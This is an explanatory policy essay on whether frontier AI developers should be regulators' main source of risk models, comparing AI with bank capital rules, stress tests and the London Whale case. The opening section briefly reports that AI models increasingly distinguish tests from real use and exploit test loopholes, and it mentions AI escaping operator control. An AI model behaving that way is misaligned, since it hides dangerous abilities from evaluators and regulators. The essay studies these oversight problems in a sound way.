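# Should developers be the main source of regulators' risk models for frontier AI?

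## What a risk model is, and how a regulator comes to depend on the developer's

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Governments have begun to regulate these companies because systems that write software and speed up research might also help someone build a biological weapon, or might escape their operators' control. A regulator that wants to prevent such harms needs an account of how they could happen and how likely they are, and for now it gets most of that account from the developers. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the severe risks they track, the thresholds at which they act and what they then do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), twelve developers published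 or updated these frameworks in 2025, and most risk management in the field was still voluntary.

### The five parts

A regulator needs a *risk model*, which describes the path from a hazard to a harm, including the steps, their likelihood and the size of the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats risk modeling as a combination of two activities, building scenarios that lay out the causal steps and estimating how probable and how damaging each path is. When a person intends the harm, the risk model is called a *threat model*, and it has to cover who the attacker is, what they want and how the AI system would help them. A capability score is only an input to a risk model. A test may show that an AI system can write working malware, but it doesn't show how many people would use the malware, against whom, or how much harm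 it would do.

Two activities are too coarse a division for showing who supplied what, because somebody also decides beforehand which hazards deserve a scenario, and somebody should check afterwards whether the work is any good. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards and divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Those are stages of work inside one organisation, so this section instead uses the five parts below, which different organisations can supply.

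| Part | What it settles | Example: an AI model helps an unskilled attacker break into a company network |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Which hazards get a risk model | Cyberattack with AI help is on the list |
| Scenarios | Who does what to whom, in what order | An amateur sends convincing emails, gets an employee's password, moves through the network and copies customer data |
| Evidence | What tests, records and incidents show about each step | Results of the model attacking a practice network; logs of attempted misuse |
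| Estimates and thresholds | How likely and how costly the harm is, and how much is too much | Expected damage per year, and a limit above which the model may not go on sale |
| Check | Whether the other four hold up | An outside expert reworks the figures and repeats the tests |

### The break-in, part by part

A regulator can write the list of risks without asking anyone. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes cyber offence, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

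Outsiders can also write the scenarios, and they don't need a developer's files to do it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines types of attacker, target and method, discards the implausible and duplicate combinations, and builds nine detailed models. In one, amateurs phish for money, and in another, slightly more capable attackers buy stolen credentials and extort the victim. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.

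The estimate then follows from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. In an invented example, a thousand amateurs make ten attempts each. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets in, moves through the network and takes the data. The chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 20%, each given that the earlier steps worked. The overall chance of success is therefore 1%, which means 100 break-ins a year and, at $50,000 each, $5 million in damage. Now suppose an AI model doubles the attempts and raises the three chances to 30%, 40% and 25%. The overall chance rises to 3%, and break-ins rise to 600. Yearly damage is then $30 million, six times the earlier figure, although none of the inputs more than doubled.

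Real figures are much harder to get. Murray and colleagues took theirs for the world without AI from police, government and security-industry data. To estimate the effect of AI, they showed experts tasks from public benchmarks and asked what an attacker could do with a system able to solve them. Nine experts completed the full exercise, which covered one scenario. They disagreed far more about quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than about probabilities, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. A developer's usage logs are relevant to those quantities because they show how many people try to misuse the model and how often. The nine models also leave out the effect of safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's abilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by using a model with downloadable weights.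 To give a company credit for its safeguards, a regulator has to know how often they fail against real users, and the company keeps that record in its logs.

Governments can produce some of the evidence themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that a model had, for the first time, got through one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, although that network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do,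 but weaker evidence of what an amateur with an ordinary account can get out of them, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off.

The threshold, by contrast, depends on how much expected damage a society will accept. That is a judgement about values, and access to the model's inner workings does not settle it. US aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite that figure as the kind of limit that would be possible for AI if risk were estimated in terms of harm.

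They also tried a small version of the check. Before sending a risk model to a cybersecurity expert for review, they falsified three of its twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer and one model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that an outsider can catch bad estimates when the whole reasoning is written out. To catch bad evidence, the checker also needs to see the tests and records behind it.

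### Why the regulator cannot see for itself

A regulator is in a state of *epistemic dependence* when it relies on a firm for beliefs that it cannot form or test on its own. In AI the dependence starts with plain possession. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up a list of what developers could usefully report to governments, and it doubles as an inventory of the gap: current and upcoming training runs, usage statistics, results of internal safety tests, incidents, and near misses that hurt nobody. (Some of the group worked at Google DeepMind, so the inventory comes partly from people who had seen the shelves.)

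The gap is widest for models that a company has not released. Regulators can learn about a released product without its maker's help, through users' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports, but they have no such sources for a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. These systems may matter most, since developers often run them with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change code or start training runs. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill of September 2025, would let the government demand code, training data and the model itself from developers, but officials have to know that a system exists before they can ask for it. *What Should Frontier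 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes regular reports on such models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, which would give officials a starting point for such requests.

AI systems can also change quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools through February. By March the assessment may describe a system that no longer exists. Under the rules they studied in the EU, California and New York, the company largely judges for itself whether a change was big enough to report.

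Few people also know both AI and the relevant field of risk, which is partly why SaferAI's researchers experimented with language models as stand-in experts in the methodology paper. Two trends are making a regulator's own observations less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that non-public information will matter more over time, in part because developers may publish less about systems that criminals and states already misuse.

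Legislation can't easily fix the shortage of experts or the speed of AI development, but it can give regulators more access to information. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work inside the plants and see monitoring data in real time, and that drug companies hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for something similar in AI, with officials who have powers to gather information and wide discretion in using them, because no other form of regulation would be adequate. A good part of regulators' dependence on developers therefore reflects what legislatures have chosen to require.

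### How a risk goes missing

A regulator that reads a developer's risk model sees only the risks the developer included. A risk may be missing because the developer knew of it and withheld it, because nobody studied it, or because the developer ruled it out of scope. A regulator needs different evidence to discover each kind of omission.

A company that withholds a risk from its filing leaves evidence in its own records, such as a test result, memo or email that predates the filing and contradicts it. Courts and inspectors can obtain these records, and employees can disclose them. Outside testing can show that the risk is real, but not that the company knew about it.

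If a developer hasn't studied a risk, it has no findings for a regulator to uncover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that transparency from developers is only as useful as the information they have. Such a gap comes to light when an independent test or an accident reveals the risk and the company's records show no attempt to look for it. A company that suspects a problem and prefers not to know is harder to identify, because from outside it looks the same as one that is simply unaware. Perhaps the only evidence that distinguishes the two is a record of a manager turning down a proposed study.

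A risk that the company ruled out of scope is the easiest to find, since anyone can compare the company's list with one from another source. It is also easy to overlook, because a scope statement looks like a formality. Ziosi and colleagues note that scoping, an early step, determines which impacts get attention and how much risk counts as acceptable, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A narrow scope does not prove a commercial motive, though. The methodology paper from SaferAI, which sells no frontier model, does not claim to cover diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks.

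### When a risk threatens the business

The suspicion about developers is more specific than carelessness. It is that they leave out the risks that would cost them money. To examine it in banking or aviation as well as in AI, one needs a test that does not depend on the industry:

> If the company had described the risk in the document its regulator reads, at the size the evidence supported at the time, would it have had to delay, withdraw, restrict or redesign something that earned it money or was about to?

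If so, the risk is *business-threatening*. "Had to" means that a rule, the regulator's normal practice or the company's own published commitments would have required it. Embarrassment and extra paperwork do not count. The phrase about the evidence of the time excludes hindsight.

The test applies to a risk of a given size, not to a topic such as cyber misuse. Listing cyber misuse in a policy document doesn't threaten anyone's revenue. The risk of the amateur break-in still fails the test if an honest estimate of it leads only to a filter on requests that no legitimate customer makes. It passes if the estimate means delaying the model's release by three months or shutting out the security firms that pay for it.

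A risk's absence from a company's risk model doesn't show why it was left out, since companies also overlook risks they could admit without hurting their business. To show that companies tend to leave out risks that threaten their business, one would have to find that those risks are missing more often than equally grave ones that are harmless to admit.

### What "main source" means

Whether developers should be the main source of a regulator's risk models depends on who should supply each of the five parts, and the answer can differ from part to part. Touzet and colleagues outline one division of the work in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance.

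One view is that the developer should write the risk model and the regulator should review it, because only the developer knows the system well enough. Along these lines, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a company might submit a structured safety case before a large training run. The opposing view is that regulators and independent bodies should supply as much of the risk model as they can, because a company cannot be trusted to describe risks that would hurt its sales.

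Nine cases bear on the dispute. Five come from older fields: bank capital rules, bank stress tests, the testing of drugs and pesticides, the Boeing 737 MAX, and the EU's rules for online platforms. Four come from AI: the developers' safety frameworks, the EU's regime, the laws of three US states, and the work of outside evaluators and government institutes. The same questions apply to each. Who listed the risks, wrote the scenarios, produced the evidence, set the estimates and thresholds, and did the checking? If a risk was missing, had the company withheld it, never studied it, or ruled it out of scope, and was the risk business-threatening? The older cases are biased in a way no method of comparison can remove, because courts and inquiries mostly open a company's files after something has gone wrong. The record is therefore far better evidence of how omissions happen than of how often they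 do.

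## Banks' own risk models as the basis for their capital rules

Large banks have calculated their own risk for regulators since the late 1990s, and economists have had time to compare those calculations with later outcomes. Few industries provide such good evidence of how far a company will distort an estimate when an accurate one would cost it money.

The estimates determine how much capital a bank needs. *Capital* is the shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 and still repay its depositors in full. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so most banks would rather hold less capital.

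### From fixed weights to the banks' own figures

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and other bank regulators, sets common capital standards that its members write into national law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted loans into a few categories with fixed *risk weights*. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% and a mortgage 50%, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total, so $100 million of company loans required $8 million of capital and $100 million of mortgages required $4 million. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, recall that the accord was praised for harmonising the rules and criticised for its simple weights. A loan to a sound multinational required as much capital as a loan to a company near bankruptcy, so a bank could lend to weaker companies and earn more interest without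 holding more capital.

Big banks had built statistical models to manage their own trading. In 1996 the Committee allowed them to use these models to set their capital for *market risk*, the risk of losses when prices move, and in 2004 its second accord, Basel II, extended this to loans. Supervisors, the bank regulators who have continuing access to a bank and wide discretion over what to examine, had sensible reasons to agree. The banks held years of records on their borrowers, their models could follow a portfolio that changed every day, and the prospect of a lower capital requirement gave them a reason to measure risk better. According to *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* (Houben, 2018), regulators usually rely on banks' own figures because the industry is too complex for them to do the analysis themselves.

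The banks supplied only the data and the estimates for the risk model. The Committee listed the risks and wrote the formulas and thresholds that turn an estimate into a capital requirement. For trading, it also designed a check of the estimates against actual results.

### Value at risk and the traffic light

A bank's *value at risk* (VaR) is the loss it should rarely exceed over a given period. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. VaR doesn't measure how much more the bank will lose on those days.

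To calculate its capital requirement from VaR, the bank first converts the one-day figure to a ten-day one. A common shortcut is to multiply it by the square root of ten, which gives $316 million. The bank then multiplies the result by at least three, so the requirement is at least about $949 million.

The check works through the multiplier. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), the bank counts its *exceptions*, the days in the past twelve months on which it lost more than its VaR. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier, in a scheme that bankers call the traffic light:

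| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital for a one-day VaR of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $949 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $1,075 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $1,107 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $1,154 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $1,186 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $1,217 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $1,265 million |

The yellow zone exists because chance affects the number of exceptions. An accurate model produces five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. A model that covers only 98% of days should produce five on average, but it stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. The Committee therefore requires a bank in the yellow zone to apply the higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is close to automatic, and a supervisor who finds a serious fault can forbid the bank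 to use the model.

A bank can still save capital by understating its risk. Suppose it reports a 98% VaR as a 99% one. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, its VaR is about 12% too low, and so is its capital in a year in the green zone. Weighting each multiplier by the Committee's probabilities gives an average multiplier of 3.32 for this bank and 3.05 for an honest one, so the understatement saves about 4% of capital after penalties. The penalties also come later than the saving, which matters to a bank that is short of capital now.

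### Banks that need a low figure

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks' VaR models failed more often when the banks had more need of a low figure, which should not happen if the failures are accidental. It used data from 2002 to 2013 on banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. When a bank's equity (roughly, its capital) fell as a share of its assets, its losses exceeded its own VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. In the first draft, circulated in 2014, a fall of one standard deviation tripled the number of these exceptions. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and at times when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when a supervisor most needs accurate figures.

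Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because they reduce a bank's equity and also move prices further than its model predicts. Begley and colleagues therefore separated errors in forecasting volatility from the effect of incentives. They also examined a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting jumps, and the results there supported a causal link between the wish to save capital and under-reporting. Sizova, an economist who collected a larger dataset by hand, also found evidence of under-reporting.

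A bank can get a low VaR without falsifying any data, because it has to choose how many years of prices to feed into the model and how to simulate future prices. Each choice may be defensible by itself. Statistics can't show whether anyone at the bank made those choices to get a low VaR, but internal records sometimes can.

### The London Whale

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes what happened inside JPMorgan, using the bank's emails, recorded calls and interviews with staff. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits. A few of the office's traders in London built up positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when companies default. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale.

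In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Management temporarily raised the limit rather than selling enough positions to get back under it, and at the end of the month the bank switched to a new VaR model that the office had developed for itself. Reported VaR fell by about half, which ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand, and it contained calculation errors. From January to April the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times. The positions eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

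The trade article *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* traces the affair to a bungled attempt to reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, and so its capital requirement. It quotes the head trader, Bruno Iksil, telling a colleague that the book was growing "more and more monstrous". JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012, after the scandal broke. Four months later, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, it revised the model again and lowered the whole bank's VaR by 20%.

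JPMorgan had studied this risk. Its old model gave a higher figure, and the bank replaced the model when that figure became inconvenient. The case also shows a weakness in the traffic light. A back-test compares VaR with the day's reported profit or loss, so a desk that understates its losses can also hide its exceptions. JPMorgan's traders changed how they valued their positions as daily losses mounted in early 2012. One case doesn't establish how often this happens.

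### Internal ratings

For loans, Basel II introduced the *internal ratings-based approach*. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. In a simpler version, the bank estimates only the probability and the supervisor supplies the rest. The Committee's formula then calculates the losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years.

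For example, a bank might have a $100 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1%, then under the formula 14% of such borrowers would default in the very bad year. The formula subtracts the 1% the bank should expect anyway and multiplies the remainder by 45%, which gives 5.9%. An adjustment for the length of the loan raises this to 7.4%, so the bank needs $7.4 million of capital. If the bank halves its estimate of the probability to 0.5%, the same steps give $5.6 million, a quarter less. In the illustrative table the Committee issued with Basel II, the risk weight falls from 92.32% to 69.61%.

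Loans are also much harder to back-test than trades. A bank with 1,000 borrowers at a stated 0.5% expects five defaults in a year. Ten defaults could mean that the true probability is 1%, or that the economy had a bad year, and the supervisor has to wait another year for the next count. (A regulator of frontier AI has less to count still, because the gravest harms on its list have not happened.)

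Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, avoided the problem by using loan-level data from Germany, where banks moved to the new approach in stages. In the same years, some loans were under the banks' models and others still had fixed weights. An earlier version of the paper found that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that states 0.5% when the true rate is 1% makes an error of that size, and the example above shows its effect. Loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates than the others, yet had significantly lower risk weights.

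The financial crisis fell within the period and might explain part of the gap, since a bank's estimate is supposed to be a long-run average. But it doesn't explain why the modelled loans did worse than other loans in the same economy, or why, as the 2022 version reports, banks with more to gain under-reported more. The most damaging evidence is Behn and colleagues' finding that banks charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and withheld it from the capital calculation.

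### The same loan, rated by different banks

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company under one contract, and each reports its own estimate of the company's probability of default. This comes close to an experiment in which the risk stays the same and only the incentive to understate it varies. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital gave lower ones. The result held after they allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it can't be explained just by some banks always being more optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, where a lower estimate saves more capital or is harder to dispute.

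Plosser and Santos estimate that the difference in default probability across a whole portfolio is up to one percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by as much as a third. An increase of that size would raise a ratio of 9% to 12% without any new capital. These are upper limits, and most banks would gain less.

A bank with plenty of capital can report a high risk estimate and carry on as before, but one close to its minimum capital requirement may have to cut lending or sell new shares. The same risk can therefore threaten one bank's business and be harmless to another. Banks under this pressure reported lower estimates of the same risk.

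### Do the banks simply know more?

The case for using banks' own estimates is that banks know their borrowers. One lender may have dealt with a company for twenty years while another joined the syndicate last month, so their estimates ought to differ, and a rule that forced them to agree would discard knowledge. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) gives this view some support. Nine large US banks disagreed widely about default probabilities on the loans they shared, but only a few were systematically high or low. Using confidential supervisory data, *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) linked such disagreement partly to differences between credit models. Borrowers also paid more where the disagreement came from the models, the banks' incentives or unequal access to private information, so at least some of it reflected things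 that mattered to lenders.

Private knowledge is a poor explanation for what Plosser and Santos found, though. A bank's knowledge of a borrower has no obvious connection with how much capital the bank holds. And if the low-capital banks had given lower estimates because they knew something other banks didn't, their estimates should have been at least as good a guide to the loans' interest rates as the other banks' estimates, but they were a worse guide.

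Firestone and Rezende's result limits the charge against the banks. Much of the variation between banks is ordinary disagreement, and a supervisor who treated every low estimate as a deception would usually be wrong. The bias is concentrated among banks that are short of capital. The German banks' interest rates suggest that they knew their borrowers and used that knowledge to price loans but not to calculate their capital. A regulator who relies on a company because it knows more needs a way to get the company to report what it knows.

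### The output floor

The Basel Committee's fix, agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III, limits what banks can gain from understating their risks rather than trying to make them more truthful. Each bank calculates its capital requirement twice, once with its own models and once under a *standardised approach* with weights that regulators set. The trade press article *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* explains that the *output floor* prevents the modelled requirement from falling below 72.5% of the standardised one.

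Suppose all of a bank's loans were company loans like the one above, with a standardised weight of 100%. The floor would require it to hold at least $5.8 million of capital for every $100 million of loans. Lowering the stated default probability from 1% to 0.5% would still save the bank $1.6 million, but going down to 0.25% would save nothing more. Without the floor, the requirement at 0.25% would be $4 million. The floor also applies to a bank whose borrowers really do have a 0.25% chance of default, so that bank has less reason to seek out safe borrowers. The 1988 weights drew the same complaint, and the floor brings part of the problem back.

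The Basel Committee counted the floor as in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, although the article *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* notes that only about a third had fully implemented every revised standard. The floor rises in steps, and the Committee's figures suggest that it will set the capital requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and, according to Eurofi (2026), will apply most of them from January 2027.

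The United States plans to go further. In March 2026 its regulators proposed a single set of calculations for the largest and most internationally active banks. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that this would eliminate the current approaches based on banks' internal models. Mondaq reports that banks could no longer use their models for credit and operational risk, but trading desks could keep theirs, with no output floor. Stress tests add a separate requirement. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

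Another law firm's analysis, Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), reproduces the regulators' figures for the nine bank holding companies that would have to use the new calculations. Their assets weighted for credit risk total $7.2 trillion under the existing standardised approach and $4.9 trillion, about a third less, under the approach that uses their own models. Part of that difference may arise because the assets are safer than the standardised approach's fixed weights imply, but the totals don't show how much.

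The proposal also leaves one important judgement to the banks. A loan to a company that the bank itself rates as investment grade, meaning unlikely to default, would get a weight of 65%. A $100 million loan would then require $5.2 million of capital, instead of $8 million at a weight of 100%. The bank would need to have its rating system independently validated every year, including a comparison with outside information.

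## Bank stress tests: whose model, whose scenario

A regulator that distrusts a bank's estimates can also make its own. The United States does this in its annual stress test, which calculates how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. The European Union runs a similar test but leaves the calculation to the banks. In both places the authorities write the recession scenario, so the main difference is whose model estimates the resulting losses.

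### From a recession to a capital requirement

A stress test begins with a *scenario*, a set of figures for the economy over the next few years. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), first chooses a path for unemployment and then fits the other figures to it, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) summarises the 2026 scenario, in which unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property values fall by 39%.

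The banks supply data on what they own, in some cases loan by loan. A *loss model* then uses the data to estimate what each bank would lose in the scenario. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of mortgages. The model might predict that borrowers who owe 5% of that sum will default in the recession, and that the bank will recover 60% of what they owe. The bank would lose $400 million on its mortgages.

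Repeating the exercise for everything else the bank owns might bring its total losses to $9 billion. Over the same period it might earn $6 billion from interest and fees. If it started with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital would drop to $9 billion and its capital ratio would drop from 12% to 9%.

That drop has a direct consequence. Since 2020 the Fed has set each large bank a *stress capital buffer*, which equals the fall in the ratio from its starting point to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5%. If the bank in the example plans to pay $500 million in dividends, its buffer is 3.5%. It has to hold this on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, and if it dips into the buffer it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. (The very largest banks have a further surcharge.)

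A modest change in the loss model changes the buffer substantially. If projected losses were $8 billion instead of $9 billion, the buffer would be 2.5%, and the bank would need $1 billion less capital.

### Who runs the loss model

In the US test, the Fed's staff run the loss models and use the same parameters for every bank, so two banks with identical loans get the same projected losses. The biggest banks must also run their own tests on the Fed's scenario. Supervisors use those results to judge how well a bank understands its risks, but they set its capital buffer from the Fed's figures.

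The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, leads the European stress test every two years. All the banks use the same scenario and method, but each projects its losses with its own models. Supervisors then challenge the projections, partly by comparing them with benchmarks. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that the EBA does not publish its benchmarks for credit losses, so outsiders can't tell how strongly supervisors challenged the banks' projections.

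| Part of the risk model | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The Fed | EU authorities |
| Data | The banks | The banks |
| Loss estimates | The Fed's models | The banks' models, under a common method |
| Threshold | A fixed formula | Supervisors' judgement, bank by bank |
| Check | The Fed's own staff, with public comment since 2025 | Supervisors, with unpublished benchmarks |

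The European design has some advantages. A model with one set of parameters for the whole industry will misjudge an unusual bank, such as one that lends only to customers it has known for decades. A bank that has to build its own model may also learn about its own weaknesses. The drawback, as with internal ratings, is that the bank gains if its model produces a low estimate of risk.

### How European banks' models changed between tests

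Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for signs of this in the EU tests of 2014 and 2016. A bank's projected losses could differ between the two tests because the scenario, the bank's loans or its model had changed. They wanted to isolate the effect of model changes without access to any bank's model.

Niepmann and Stebunovs borrowed a method from *Back-testing European stress tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017). The published results include the economic scenario and the losses the banks project under it, so one can estimate how the projections respond to the economy and, in effect, reconstruct the banks' models without access to them. They could then estimate what the 2014 models would have projected for the 2016 scenario, allowing for changes in the riskiness of the loans.

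A hypothetical bank projected losses of 3% of its loans in 2014. Under the harsher 2016 scenario, its old model would have projected 4%, but the bank reported a projection of 3.1%. The new scenario therefore added 1 percentage point to its projected losses, and changes to its model reduced them by 0.9 points.

Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also had the largest reductions from model changes, so projected losses varied less than the scenarios implied. The model changes were larger at banks that relied more on internal ratings, and they helped explain why investors reacted differently to different banks' results.

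In a later summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs describe this as manipulation by some banks, but the evidence is weaker than that word suggests. A bank may change its model because the old one was poor or because a supervisor objected to it. The 4% in the example is also an estimate, and it enters the calculation twice. If it is too high, both the effect of the scenario and the reduction from the model change look too large. Such errors would produce some of the pattern even if no bank had adjusted anything. They are a less plausible explanation for the link with internal ratings, where banks have more freedom to choose their own parameters.

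The study also covers only one pair of tests, and both economists worked at the Fed, which runs the rival design. An earlier back-test, covering the 2011 and 2014 tests, judged the banks' loss models more favorably. Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge in their slides that it found them informative and not biased. The two results could both be right, since a bank could have an accurate model in 2014 and then change it to project smaller losses in 2016, which would offset most of the effect of the supervisors' harsher scenario.

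### A regulator's own model that failed

If the European test is weak because banks control the models, having the regulator build the model seems safer. The United States tried this before the financial crisis with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which mattered more to the housing market than any bank.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), wrote its own stress test and used it to set their capital requirements. In September 2008 the government took over both companies to prevent their collapse. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes OFHEO's test as fully disclosed and says that it "failed spectacularly".

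Their later version, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), examines the part of OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and traces the failure to two faults. One was that OFHEO never changed the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force. A typical parameter measures how much more often people default when they have put little of their own money into the house. OFHEO had estimated the parameters from older loans, so when lending changed and borrowers began to default more often than the old data implied, the model kept predicting the old rate.

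The other fault was that the scenario's path for house prices was too mild. Mortgage losses are very sensitive to this path because they are tiny until prices have fallen a long way. Suppose a family buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $160,000. If the price falls by 15%, the house is worth $170,000, and a family that loses its income can still sell it and repay the loan. A scenario that stops there makes the loan look safe. But if the price falls by 30%, the house sells for $140,000 and the lender is at least $20,000 short.

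Frame and colleagues show that each fault led OFHEO to greatly underestimate credit losses, and so to require too little capital. The model was part of a published regulation, so an outsider with mortgage data could have compared its predictions with what borrowers were doing. The two companies were in the best position to make that comparison, but they had no reason to complain about a capital requirement that was too low. To change the model, OFHEO would have had to propose a new rule and take comments on it, including comments from the two companies.

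OFHEO did not have a company's motive to understate the risk, but it did so anyway, through neglect and a weak scenario. This is a serious objection to the idea that a regulator's model is safe because the regulator has nothing to sell. The failure doesn't show, however, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have done better with their own models. They overlooked the same risk from house prices as much of the market did, and they also had a motive to understate it.

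### The dispute over secret models

The Fed kept the details of its own models confidential for years. It published general descriptions of them, along with the scenarios and each bank's results, but a bank could not reproduce its result or see exactly why its buffer had gone up. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Bowman, the Fed's vice chair, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeal.

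The banks also argued on principle that a model that determines whether a bank needs another billion dollars of capital has much the same effect as a binding rule. US agencies normally have to publish a draft of such a rule and consider comments on it. The Fed announced on 23 December 2024 that it would make the test more open, but banking groups still sued it that month, demanding more transparency and a say in how it made the rules. Bowman later said she was disappointed that the Fed had needed a lawsuit to act.

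In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year and to invite comment on any material change to them and on each year's draft scenarios. It argued that banks could plan better and lend more if they knew how much capital a new line of business would require. It also proposed changes to the models.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, voted against. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) sets out ten objections. The most important is that banks could game a published model. For example, the model might predict that two kinds of company loan would each lose 4% in the recession, while a bank's own records show that one would lose 3% and the other 7%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, which pay more interest, its likely losses in a recession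 rise by $400 million, but its test result doesn't change and it has misreported nothing. Publishing the model therefore lets a bank choose loans to suit the regulator's model, whereas the European design lets it adjust its own model to suit its loans.

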